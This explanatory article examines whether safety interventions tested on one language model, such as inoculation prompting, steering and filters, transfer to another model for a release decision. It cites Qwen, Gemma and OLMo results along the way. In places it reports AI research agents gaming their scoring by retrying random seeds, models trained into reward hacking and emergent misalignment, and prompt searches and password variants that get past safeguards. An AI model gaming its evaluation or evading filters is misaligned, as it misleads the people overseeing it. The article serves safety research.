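# Using evidence from one AI model to decide whether a safety intervention is fit for release on another

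## What is carried from one model to another, and for which decision

A safety intervention is a change developers make to an AI model, or to the software around it, so that the model behaves more safely. For example, they may train a language model to refuse dangerous requests or place standing instructions before every conversation. Researchers usually test an intervention on a few models, and developers then consider it for others. The source model is the model the evidence comes from, and the target model is the one whose release someone has to decide. Whether the evidence applies to the target model depends on how much the two models have in common and on what the person deciding wants to conclude.

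### Where an intervention enters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on enormous amounts of text and other data over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it by further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They then combine the model with other software to make a usable system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with several models, a chat interface and web access. An intervention's backbone is the pretrained model it works on. A model family is a group of models that one developer publishes under a common name, usually in several sizes, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

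Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes one fine-tuning method, inoculation prompting, which trains a model on harmful examples under a prompt that asks for the harmful behaviour. The model comes to associate the behaviour with that prompt and shows it less when the prompt is absent.

Steering changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading and writing, without changing its weights. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to the activations at one chosen layer, with a strength fixed beforehand. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. Safeguards outside the model, such as input and output filters, block or flag material without changing the model.

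Developers can copy a system prompt or a filter to another model unchanged, but they have to rerun a training method on the new model. A steering vector is harder still to transfer, because two models represent things in different coordinates. Bonás and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map between the activations of a smaller and a larger model, and used it to convert a vector from the smaller model for the larger one, so the vector they tested on the larger model was different from the one they had tested on the smaller.

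### The effect on one model

For a model m, let p₀(m) be the rate of bad behaviour without the intervention and p₁(m) the rate with it. The effect is

d(m) = p₁(m) − p₀(m).

A negative value is an improvement. Effects are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 30% is an effect of +20 points. Medical statisticians call this quantity the risk difference.

Both rates must come from the same model, tasks and scoring method. This is easy with a prompt or a steering vector, since the experimenter can switch the intervention on and off. Testing a training intervention requires two trained copies of one backbone. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned each of their backbones on the harmful examples once with inoculation and once without. If they had compared the inoculated copy with the original backbone, they could not have separated the effect of inoculation from that of the harmful examples.

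### Direction, size and remaining risk

Someone may infer from a result on a source model that the intervention will also reduce bad behaviour on the target (direction), that it will reduce it by a similar amount (size), or that the treated target will be about as safe as the treated source (remaining risk). The invented figures below, which are treated as true rates with no sampling error, show that some of these claims can be true when others are false.

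| | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour without the intervention | 20% | 6% |
| Bad behaviour with the intervention | 12% | 9% |
| Effect, d(m) | −8 points | +3 points |

The claim about direction is false here because the intervention helps the source model and harms the target, which is a sign reversal. Africa and Holmes measured such a reversal on a harassment task, where a variant of inoculation prompting lowered the harassment scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model but raised an OLMo model's score from 8.8 to 20.3 out of 100. A claim about direction also needs to specify the use it applies to. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), the same prompt intervention lowered an index of pathological behaviour on three models in English, but in Japanese it raised the index only on the Llama model.

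The size of the effect can be carried over in percentage points or as a proportion, and the two give different forecasts. Subtracting the source's 8 points from the target's 6% gives −2%, which is impossible. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, contains a warning about this problem, with the example of a 10-point reduction applied to patients whose initial risk is 7%. Multiplying the target's 6% by the source's proportion (12/20, or 0.6) gives 3.6%, which is possible but still far from the 9% in the table.

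Even when an intervention has the same proportional effect on both models, its effect in percentage points depends on the starting rate. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. It prevented 80 strokes per 1,000 people in the group that started at 200 per 1,000, but only 6 in the group that started at 15. Similarly, an intervention can look much weaker on a model that rarely misbehaves, even if it reduces misbehavior by the same proportion. Anyone who wants to carry over an effect size should therefore first measure the target model without the intervention, which often takes less work than measuring it with one.

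The forecast about remaining risk, that the treated target would misbehave no more often than the treated source, does turn out true (9% against 12%), even though the intervention made the target worse. Choosing an intervention and approving a release are therefore separate decisions. To choose, the developer compares the target's rate with the intervention (9%) to its rate without it (6%) and leaves the intervention out. To approve, the developer compares the remaining rate with what is tolerable for the planned use. If the limit were 10%, the target would pass with or without the intervention, and the source would fail despite having benefited from it. An intervention can also carry over well and still leave too much risk. If it lowered another target's rate from 40% to 31%, the effect would match the source's in direction and nearly match it in points, but the rate would be far above the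 limit.

This matters for safety cases, which developers use to support a release. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context. They note that AI developers often have no fixed ground truth to test against, and so argue that the new system is no worse than a baseline. If the treated source is the baseline, the invented target would satisfy that argument even though the intervention raised its rate of bad behaviour by half. A reviewer would notice the increase only on seeing the target's untreated rate. The comparison also depends on 12% having been an acceptable rate for the source, in the same use.

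The rate of bad answers is only part of a risk. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use four factors to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm: the setting in which the model runs, the people who might misuse it, the capabilities it gives them and society's ability to absorb the damage. Nine bad answers in a hundred pose a greater risk if the model can write working attack code.

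### How far apart two models can be

The most similar target model is one from another training run of the same recipe, but results vary even between such runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language ability rather than safety, kept the data and recipe fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets some starting values and the order of the examples. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually report. A difference between one run with the intervention and one without it may therefore be partly due to chance in training, even when the developer has tested each resulting model on thousands of prompts.

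The next step is to carry evidence to a model of another size in the same family, which shares much of the recipe but differs in width or depth. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that swapping safety vectors directly between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models improved both models' results on safety benchmarks. The swap was possible only because the two models' activations happen to have the same number of dimensions. Starting rates also change with size, but not in a consistent direction across families. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger models were safer in the Gemma family and less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled and Llama families.

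To make a successor, the next version of a model, the developer may keep the base model and redo the post-training, or replace everything at once. Even when the base model stays the same, safety can change a lot. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found a large difference in safety between two versions of Qwen3-Next that share a base model, one for direct answers and one for extended reasoning. Companies that build on someone else's model may not get to decide whether to move to a successor, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier can update the model without notice.

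A model from another family usually comes from another developer, with different training data and post-training methods, so a result may not carry over. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), copies of Claude searched for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap between the teacher's performance and the best the strong model could reach on two small Qwen models, but it brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training set-up. Anthropic suspects this reflects the limits of an early trial, which tested a single idea with simple scoring. Model size and training set-up also changed along with the family, so the change of family may not be the only cause. The study also measured task performance rather than a rate of bad behaviour.

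The largest change between models is in architecture, for example from a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, to a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found several mixture-of-experts models among the safest, but it draws no firm conclusion about architecture because training data and safety efforts were not comparable across developers.

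This order ranks how much two models differ, not how much an intervention's effect will change between them. For example, a new round of post-training on the same backbone could disrupt an intervention that would still have worked after a change in model size.

### Why developers want to carry evidence over

The most obvious reason is cost. The search on the Qwen models took 800 hours of automated research and about $18,000, and Anthropic chose those models partly because they were small enough for fast experiments. Repeating every trial on a frontier model would cost far more, and most of the ideas would fail anyway.

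Limited access is another reason to use evidence from a different model. Steering requires access to a model's activations, and fine-tuning requires a way to change its weights. Outsiders often get these only with open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly, covers one closed model, GPT-4o, and none from Anthropic or Google, because those companies offered no interface for fine-tuning.

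A developer has to choose a training method before the target model exists, so the only evidence available then comes from other models. The developer can reasonably use it to decide which methods to try. If the choice is wrong, the developer loses a training run but can still find the mistake before release.

Some researchers would rely much more on small models. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose legally requiring frontier laboratories to publish small "analog" models, trained on the same data as their large ones and with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters. They estimate that each would cost under $100,000. They base the proposal on their claim that interventions found in small open models "reliably transfer" to much larger proprietary ones. However, the main experiments they cite come from two earlier papers, which transferred steering vectors between open models of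 at most 8 billion parameters, and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 came later. An analog model would be a better place to look for interventions than an unrelated open model, because it is more closely related to the target, but the claim that it could replace a test on the large model is much stronger.

### What a release decides

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes a release decision as determining which parts of an AI system become available. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an earlier scale by Solaiman that runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and programming interfaces to downloadable weights and full openness. Internal use belongs at the closed end, and it is also a decision, since a company's own staff and software may rely on a model that no customer sees. According to the *International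 AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks commonly call for a residual-risk analysis or a safety case once safeguards are in place.

The position on this scale determines how serious a wrong inference from the source model would be. A company that hosts its model can watch for bad behaviour, withdraw an intervention that backfires, or take the model down. If it releases the weights openly, it can do none of these things for copies already in circulation, and Tse and colleagues conclude that such releases should trigger extra precautions at lower capability levels.

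Open weights also change which effect matters. A filter, a system prompt or a steering vector added at run time is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. For that user, p₁ equals p₀ and the effect is zero. An intervention built into the weights is released with them, but later fine-tuning can weaken it, even unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer who plans an open release therefore needs to know the rate of bad behaviour both with the removable safeguards switched off and after the kinds of fine-tuning that users are likely to apply.

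## What happened when interventions were repeated on other models

Researchers have tested inoculation prompting, the fine-tuning method described above, on at least twelve language models, which is enough to show how one training intervention behaves when the underlying model changes. This matters in practice because developers already use the method. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic applied it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

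### Inoculation prompting and its first replications

When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, the model can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects, for instance by promoting anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The method is meant to prevent this. The developer puts an instruction asking for the bad behaviour in front of the otherwise unchanged training examples, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

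As a harmless example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general.

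To test emergent misalignment, they then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that game a scoring rule and on unpopular tastes in art and music, each time with and without the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They asked each model eight open-ended questions, a hundred times each, and had another model grade the answers. Across three training runs per setting, the models trained with the instruction gave far fewer misaligned answers for all three datasets.

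The replication used GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The same datasets caused less misalignment in these models than in GPT-4.1, and the same instruction again greatly reduced it. Tan and colleagues published these results as a chart, so readers can see the direction of the effect but have to estimate its size by eye. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish had the side effect of making it worse at learning to write in capitals, but this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

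Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same idea independently in *Inoculation Prompting* and tested it on smaller open models. They trained Qwen2-7B to write programs that pass only the test shown in the prompt, and Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews by whether they mention the ambiance. They trained Gemma 2B to tell users that their sums were right, and Qwen2-7B to write persuasive but toxic replies to Reddit posts. For each task, they compared models trained with and without the instruction, normally over at least five runs. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four tasks.

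Nearly every task used a different model, so most of these results do not show whether the effect on a task would hold on another model. The programming task is an exception, because Wichers and colleagues repeated it on Mixtral Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested what happens when a user explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. On Qwen2 and Mixtral, inoculation did not significantly change how often the model cheated on request, and it slightly lowered compliance with other kinds of harmful requests. On Qwen2.5 it raised both. A developer who relied on the Qwen2 results when moving to Qwen2.5, the next version in the same family, would have been right about ordinary use but wrong about misuse. Across the study, inoculation made two of six models more willing to follow instructions that ask for the bad behaviour.

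The choice of instruction may also not carry over from one model to another. Wichers and colleagues recommend picking the instruction that draws out the most bad behaviour before training. How much an instruction drew out predicted how well it worked in four of the five cases they checked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. On Qwen2-7B in the programming task, this gave no guidance because none of the candidate instructions drew out any cheating, although inoculation still worked. Small changes in wording also mattered. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in an instruction that told Gemma 2B to behave as if the user's solution was right made the method much less effective.

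### The same method on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo

The 2025 tests covered GPT, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mixtral models. Africa and Holmes tested newer and larger versions of Qwen and Gemma (Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B) and added OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned all three on 5,000 examples, with the same settings and three runs each. The task on which they compared the most methods used examples of reckless advice about extreme sports.

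The table reports two kinds of failure, each averaged over the three runs. The danger score, from 0 to 1, measures how reckless the model's sports advice is when nobody has asked for reckless advice. The trigger rate is the percentage of answers to eight open questions that are misaligned when the system prompt contains the inoculation instruction or a close variant. It therefore measures how easily a user can bring the bad behaviour back, not how the model behaves in ordinary use.

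| Training method | Trigger rate, Qwen | Trigger rate, Gemma | Trigger rate, OLMo | Danger, Qwen | Danger, Gemma | Danger, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 38.7% | 1.7% | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 |
| Plain inoculation | 43.9% | 28.7% | 13.9% | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 |
| Rephrased instructions | 54.8% | 38.8% | 9.1% | 0.645 | 0.220 | 0.564 |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 |
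| Inoculation adapter | 8.4% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 0.321 | 0.220 | 0.320 |
| GRAFT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| Neologism inoculation | 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.216 |

Plain inoculation lowered the trigger rate by about 10 points on Qwen and Gemma but raised it by 12 points on OLMo. The danger scores are at least as important for a release, because they reflect what ordinary users would see. Inoculation cut the danger score by more than two thirds on Qwen and Gemma but had no effect on OLMo's. An OLMo developer who adopted the method because it worked on the other two models would have gained no protection in ordinary use and given users a new way to bring out bad behaviour.

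The OLMo result comes from only three training runs, and Africa and Holmes show the range between them only in a chart. The rise is still unlikely to be chance, because the rephrased and stratified versions also raised the trigger rate, as did a version of stratified inoculation with more clean examples, which brought it to 7.2%. All four versions use an instruction in plain English, and together they make up twelve training runs. But they share one backbone and one dataset, so they don't show that other OLMo models would react the same way.

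OLMo did not react badly on every task, either. Africa and Holmes tried stratified inoculation, which mixes clean examples into the training data, on four more tasks. The next table sorts the OLMo results by the rate or score without inoculation, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Instruction typed" means someone typed the inoculation instruction or a variant of it.

| Behaviour of OLMo | Without inoculation | With stratified inoculation | Effect |
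|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding program tests, instruction typed | 93.6 | 80.9 | −12.7 |
| Hard-coding program tests, ordinary use | 87.1 | 5.7 | −81.4 |
| Harassment, instruction typed | 81.8 | 26.4 | −55.4 |
| Gaming a scoring rule, ordinary use | 44.2 | 31.3 | −12.9 |
| Dangerous sports advice, ordinary use | 42.5 | 24.4 | −18.1 |
| Agreeing with wrong sums, instruction typed | 22.5 | 32.9 | +10.4 |
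| Agreeing with wrong sums, ordinary use | 14.9 | 14.7 | −0.2 |
| Harassment, ordinary use | 8.8 | 20.3 | +11.5 |
| Misalignment after sports training, instruction typed | 1.7 | 12.2 | +10.5 |
| Misalignment after scoring-rule training, instruction typed | 0.0 | 4.0 | +4.0 |

The method helped wherever OLMo behaved badly more than 40% of the time without it, and it did nothing or made things worse wherever that rate was below 25%. A low starting rate does not fully explain the failures, because on Gemma the same method lowered misalignment after the scoring-rule training from 12.7% to 7.5% and harassment in ordinary use from 22.8% to 19.5%. Whether the method helped or hurt depended on the combination of model and task, so results from the same model on another task, or from another model on the same task, would not have reliably predicted its effect.

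Sometimes the problem an intervention is meant to prevent does not appear in the second model. Wichers and colleagues had made Gemma 2B sycophantic by training it to approve users' sums. When Africa and Holmes fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on the same kind of data, it did not become sycophantic, so they left it out of that comparison. An intervention may therefore succeed, fail, or be unnecessary on the target model, and an unnecessary one still has its side effects.

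### Improved versions have weak spots on different models

The remaining rows of the first table show attempts to repair plain inoculation, each with a different weakness. An inoculation adapter replaces the English instruction with a small set of frozen extra weights, which a user cannot type. It cut the trigger rate from 54.2% to 8.4% on Qwen but raised it from 38.7% to 44.3% on Gemma, where plain inoculation had worked.

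The methods also differ in how much useful training is lost. In the sports data, both the reckless and the clean answers contained historical background, a stand-in for something a developer would want the model to learn. Without inoculation, 89.7% of Qwen's answers and 94.5% of Gemma's included it. Plain inoculation made these two models less dangerous, but it also cut those figures to 19.3% and 14.3%. Stratified inoculation raised them to 96.2% and 77.0%.

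GRAFT uses no instruction. It sends the updates from harmful examples into separate weights and deletes those weights before the model is used. Every run on Gemma broke down at the inventors' learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so Africa and Holmes retuned it for each model. Even after retuning, GRAFT kept the historical background in only 12.7% of Gemma's answers, compared with 89.2% of Qwen's and 75.7% of OLMo's.

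Africa and Holmes's own method, neologism inoculation, replaces the English instruction with a new trained word that exists only inside the model and is removed before release. It kept the background in 89.2% of Gemma's answers but in only 48.8% of OLMo's. The results on these two models would lead a developer to choose different methods. GRAFT was better on all three measures on OLMo, but on Gemma it was only slightly safer and lost nearly all of the wanted behaviour.

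Resistance to attack also differed by model. Africa and Holmes ran a computer search for system prompts that would bring the reckless advice back. Under the worst prompt for each model, Qwen's neologism version gave believable dangerous sports advice in 4% of its answers, compared with 71% for Gemma's and 42% for OLMo's. If they had tested only Qwen, they could have reported that the method withstands this attack.

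Some of the variation arises even on the same base model. For the programming task, Africa and Holmes trained four different new words in the same way on Qwen. The resulting models hard-coded tests in between 4% and 14% of cases, and the researchers found no reliable way to choose a good word in advance. A developer who repeats the method on a target model will get one result from a similar range, or perhaps a wider one.

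### A method that automated researchers found on small models

Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers approach the problem from the search for new methods. In April 2026, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the search described above, for ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

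share recovered = (s − w) / (c − w).

Here w is the weak teacher's performance, c is the strong model's performance when it learns from correct labels, and s is its performance when it learns from the teacher. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base. Their task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

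That figure probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and some gamed the set-up, for example by trying random seeds until one scored well. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating, but the best result from a very large number of attempts still tends to be partly due to luck.

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to new tasks with the same pair of models, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on programming. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on programming, where it relied on judgements that the untrained student made poorly.

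The method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78 on the Qwen models, according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues. Anthropic's summary instead describes it as the agents' most effective method, which would be the one that scored 0.97. If the technical report is correct, how the 0.97 method would do on a Claude model is unknown.

The method Wen and colleagues did try first asks the untrained strong model, in several phrasings, which of two replies is better. It uses the strength of these preferences to estimate where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, then corrects the teacher's labels before training. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out test, which is within the noise. They traced the problem to the first step, where the base model's preferences on Anthropic's production data were too weak to use for correcting the labels. They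 suspect that a better way of asking, such as letting the model reason before it chooses, might have helped.

The method may therefore still work on Sonnet 4, but the result shows that a large gain on one model can depend on a property that nobody has checked on the next. Here that property was the strength of the untrained model's preferences, which the developer could have measured on the target model before training it.

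### Methods that held on larger models

The August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had much better results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, the agents trained one small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma or OLMo family. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

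For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score that a method closed on each benchmark. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

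For each of ten failures, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods, picked the one that scored best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The chosen methods still improved scores on that benchmark for all ten failures. On both the original and the larger models, the methods also did better than no treatment in almost all comparisons using Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

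The Petri results are the stronger evidence because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose the methods. They acknowledge a related bias in their comparison with human researchers, because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, which makes it too high on average. The change of model was also modest. The largest original had 7 billion parameters, so the larger models cannot have had much more than 33 billion, which is about the size of the models on which Africa and Holmes found their reversals. Chen and colleagues used only one original and one larger model for each failure, so their ten successes show that methods often still work when model size changes, but not how any one method would perform across several model families.

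The two studies may have had different outcomes because their agents worked against different numbers of tests. The April agents improved their methods against a single dataset, and Anthropic afterwards recommended letting such agents test against several. The August agents had to improve on several benchmarks, and when Chen and colleagues had them work on only one, the results did not generalise. Training against varied tests seems to select for methods that depend less on the peculiarities of any one test. Neither study varied the range of tests while holding the change of model fixed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

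Anthropic also ran a test on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix this model, and Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best solution needed just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 searched for its methods on the early Opus version itself, so the result does not show that an intervention found on small models transfers to a frontier model. Anthropic reused the search procedure and found a new intervention for the new model. This may be the better plan for a developer with access to the target model, since the evidence then comes from that model. The evidence is still incomplete for a release decision, because Anthropic did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement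 learning on other tasks, and it measured only a limited set of abilities that the training might have damaged.

### Whether safeguards outside the weights carry over better

Developers can copy a filter or a standing instruction to another model unchanged, but only part of its effect is sure to stay the same. A filter that blocks a particular word will block that word with any model. How much harm this prevents depends on what the model does with everything the filter lets through.

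One method that Africa and Holmes tested, password-locked inoculation, trains a model to show the bad behaviour only when the prompt contains a secret password, which the developer then blocks. The ways around this filter differed between models. On Qwen, near-spellings of the password, or spellings with numbers in place of letters, brought back the reckless advice, even when the filter corrected for unusual spelling. On Gemma, almost any variant did. On OLMo, the surrounding sentence was enough without any password. A filter designed around Qwen's weaknesses would have missed OLMo's.

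There is less evidence on standing instructions. Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with training models normally and adding a safety instruction only at the time of use. The instruction made little difference to Llama 3 8B on the restaurant reviews, and the best of seven such instructions reduced Gemma 2B's sycophancy only slightly. Inoculation did better in both cases. Because each test used a different task, the results cannot show whether the effect of an instruction varies less between models than the effect of training.

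External safeguards cost less to check because the developer can measure their effect on the target model without training a second copy. This is a good reason to test them on the target instead of assuming that results from another model will hold.

### What the published record leaves out

Researchers and companies have more reason to publish a method that works than one that fails, which could make transfer look more reliable than it is. None of these studies measured how many failed attempts went unpublished, so the size of this bias is unknown. But Wen and colleagues did report the failed trial on Sonnet 4, and Wichers and colleagues reported the two models that inoculation made easier to misuse.

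The OLMo reversal appears in a paper that proposes a replacement for plain inoculation, so a poor result for the older method supported the proposal. That incentive can lead researchers to find real failures, but it can also lead them to test the older method under unfavourable conditions. There is some reason to trust the result here, because Africa also worked on the 2025 paper by Tan and colleagues, and he and Holmes used the same training settings for every inoculation method without tuning them to the results.

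The five studies discussed here are biased in their choice of models. All five used a Qwen model, while only two used OLMo. If researchers keep developing methods on the same few families, the methods will come to suit those families, and even many successes will provide little evidence about a model from another family. Before counting such successes in favor of a release, whoever decides on the release should ask the developer for a list of every model on which it tried the intervention, including those where it gave up.

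## Finding the reasons an effect changes size or sign

A moderator is a property of a model, or of the way people use it, that changes the size or sign of an intervention's effect. When inoculation prompting helped Qwen and Gemma but backfired on OLMo, some moderator must have differed between them. If a developer knows what that moderator is, they can measure it on the target model, often without training anything, and anticipate problems before running a full test.

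### A baseline too low to improve

As with the blood-pressure treatment, an intervention can do little to reduce bad behaviour that is already rare. A low starting rate can therefore explain why an effect vanishes but not why it reverses, so if the rate of bad behaviour goes up, the developer has to look for another moderator.

The developer checks the baseline by running the untreated target on the same prompts as the source. If the target's baseline is low, the test needs more prompts. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a fall from 20% to 10% with 80% probability requires about 200 prompts in each condition, while detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300. A test that was large enough for the source can therefore miss the effect on the target, even if the intervention still halves the rate.

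### Whether the model can and will follow the instruction

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training. Three moderators can stop the instruction from working: the model may follow instructions poorly, earlier safety training may make it refuse, or it may lack the ability to produce the behaviour. In all three cases, the first sign is that the untreated target model does not show the behaviour when the developer asks for it.

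Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested each of these cases in *Inoculation Adapters*. They trained a base model, which follows system prompts unreliably, on answers that combined capital letters (wanted) with sycophancy (unwanted). They trained a safety-trained model on hate speech, which it refused to write when instructed. For the missing ability, they used French answers written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. The cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. Across these experiments, inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods tested. The hate speech result means that more safety training on the target model can stop a safety method from working, even if the method worked on a source model with less safety training.

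Giving the model a harmless instruction of the same form, such as to end every answer with a set phrase, helps to tell the three explanations apart. If the model ignores that too, it follows instructions poorly. If it obeys the harmless instruction but declines the harmful one, safety training is the likely reason. If it tries to follow the harmful instruction but fails, it lacks the ability. However, the model can gain that ability through later training. In the cipher experiment, the quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, around 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. A check before training would have found no cipher and could not have predicted that one would appear.

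A developer can sometimes avoid a moderator's influence by changing the method. Riché and colleagues' adapters, the frozen extra weights described earlier, do not depend on the model following any instruction, and they suppressed the unwanted trait in all three experiments.

### Behaviour already latent from pretraining

Pretraining leaves a model with habits and knowledge that it uses only some of the time. An intervention that seems to teach a model something may only make an existing habit more frequent, in which case a model without that habit gains nothing. In the best-known example, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues gave ten models the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless.

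In the normal version of this training, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Shao and colleagues changed only the reward rule. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, before this training.

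| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | +21.4 |
| An answer in the requested box format | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Among other model families, the two OLMo models improved significantly only when correct answers were rewarded, and random rewards made base Llama models reliably worse.

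Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct far more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. To test whether the code itself mattered, the researchers skipped the training and forced each model to begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

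| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Effect of the forced sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | – | 3.0% | +10.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
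| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −28.6 |

(The paper also prints 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without Python, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall score.)

Adding one sentence to the prompt helped three models and hurt five, and the effect had opposite signs even in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For the four models that already wrote code without the added sentence, the developer could have predicted the sign by sampling answers without it and comparing the accuracy of those that used Python with those that didn't. The other four models had no Python answers to compare, and the added sentence helped one of them.

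Shao and colleagues also changed the rewards so that no answer containing Python could earn one. With this change, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse under the format and wrong-answer rewards, but now gained 8.9 and 5.5 points. Code reasoning is only part of the explanation, though, since the wrong-answer reward helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 just as much after the change.

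### The dispute over contaminated test data

Another possibility is that the Qwen models had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problems. If the model had memorized the answers, the training may only have made it recall them more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation.

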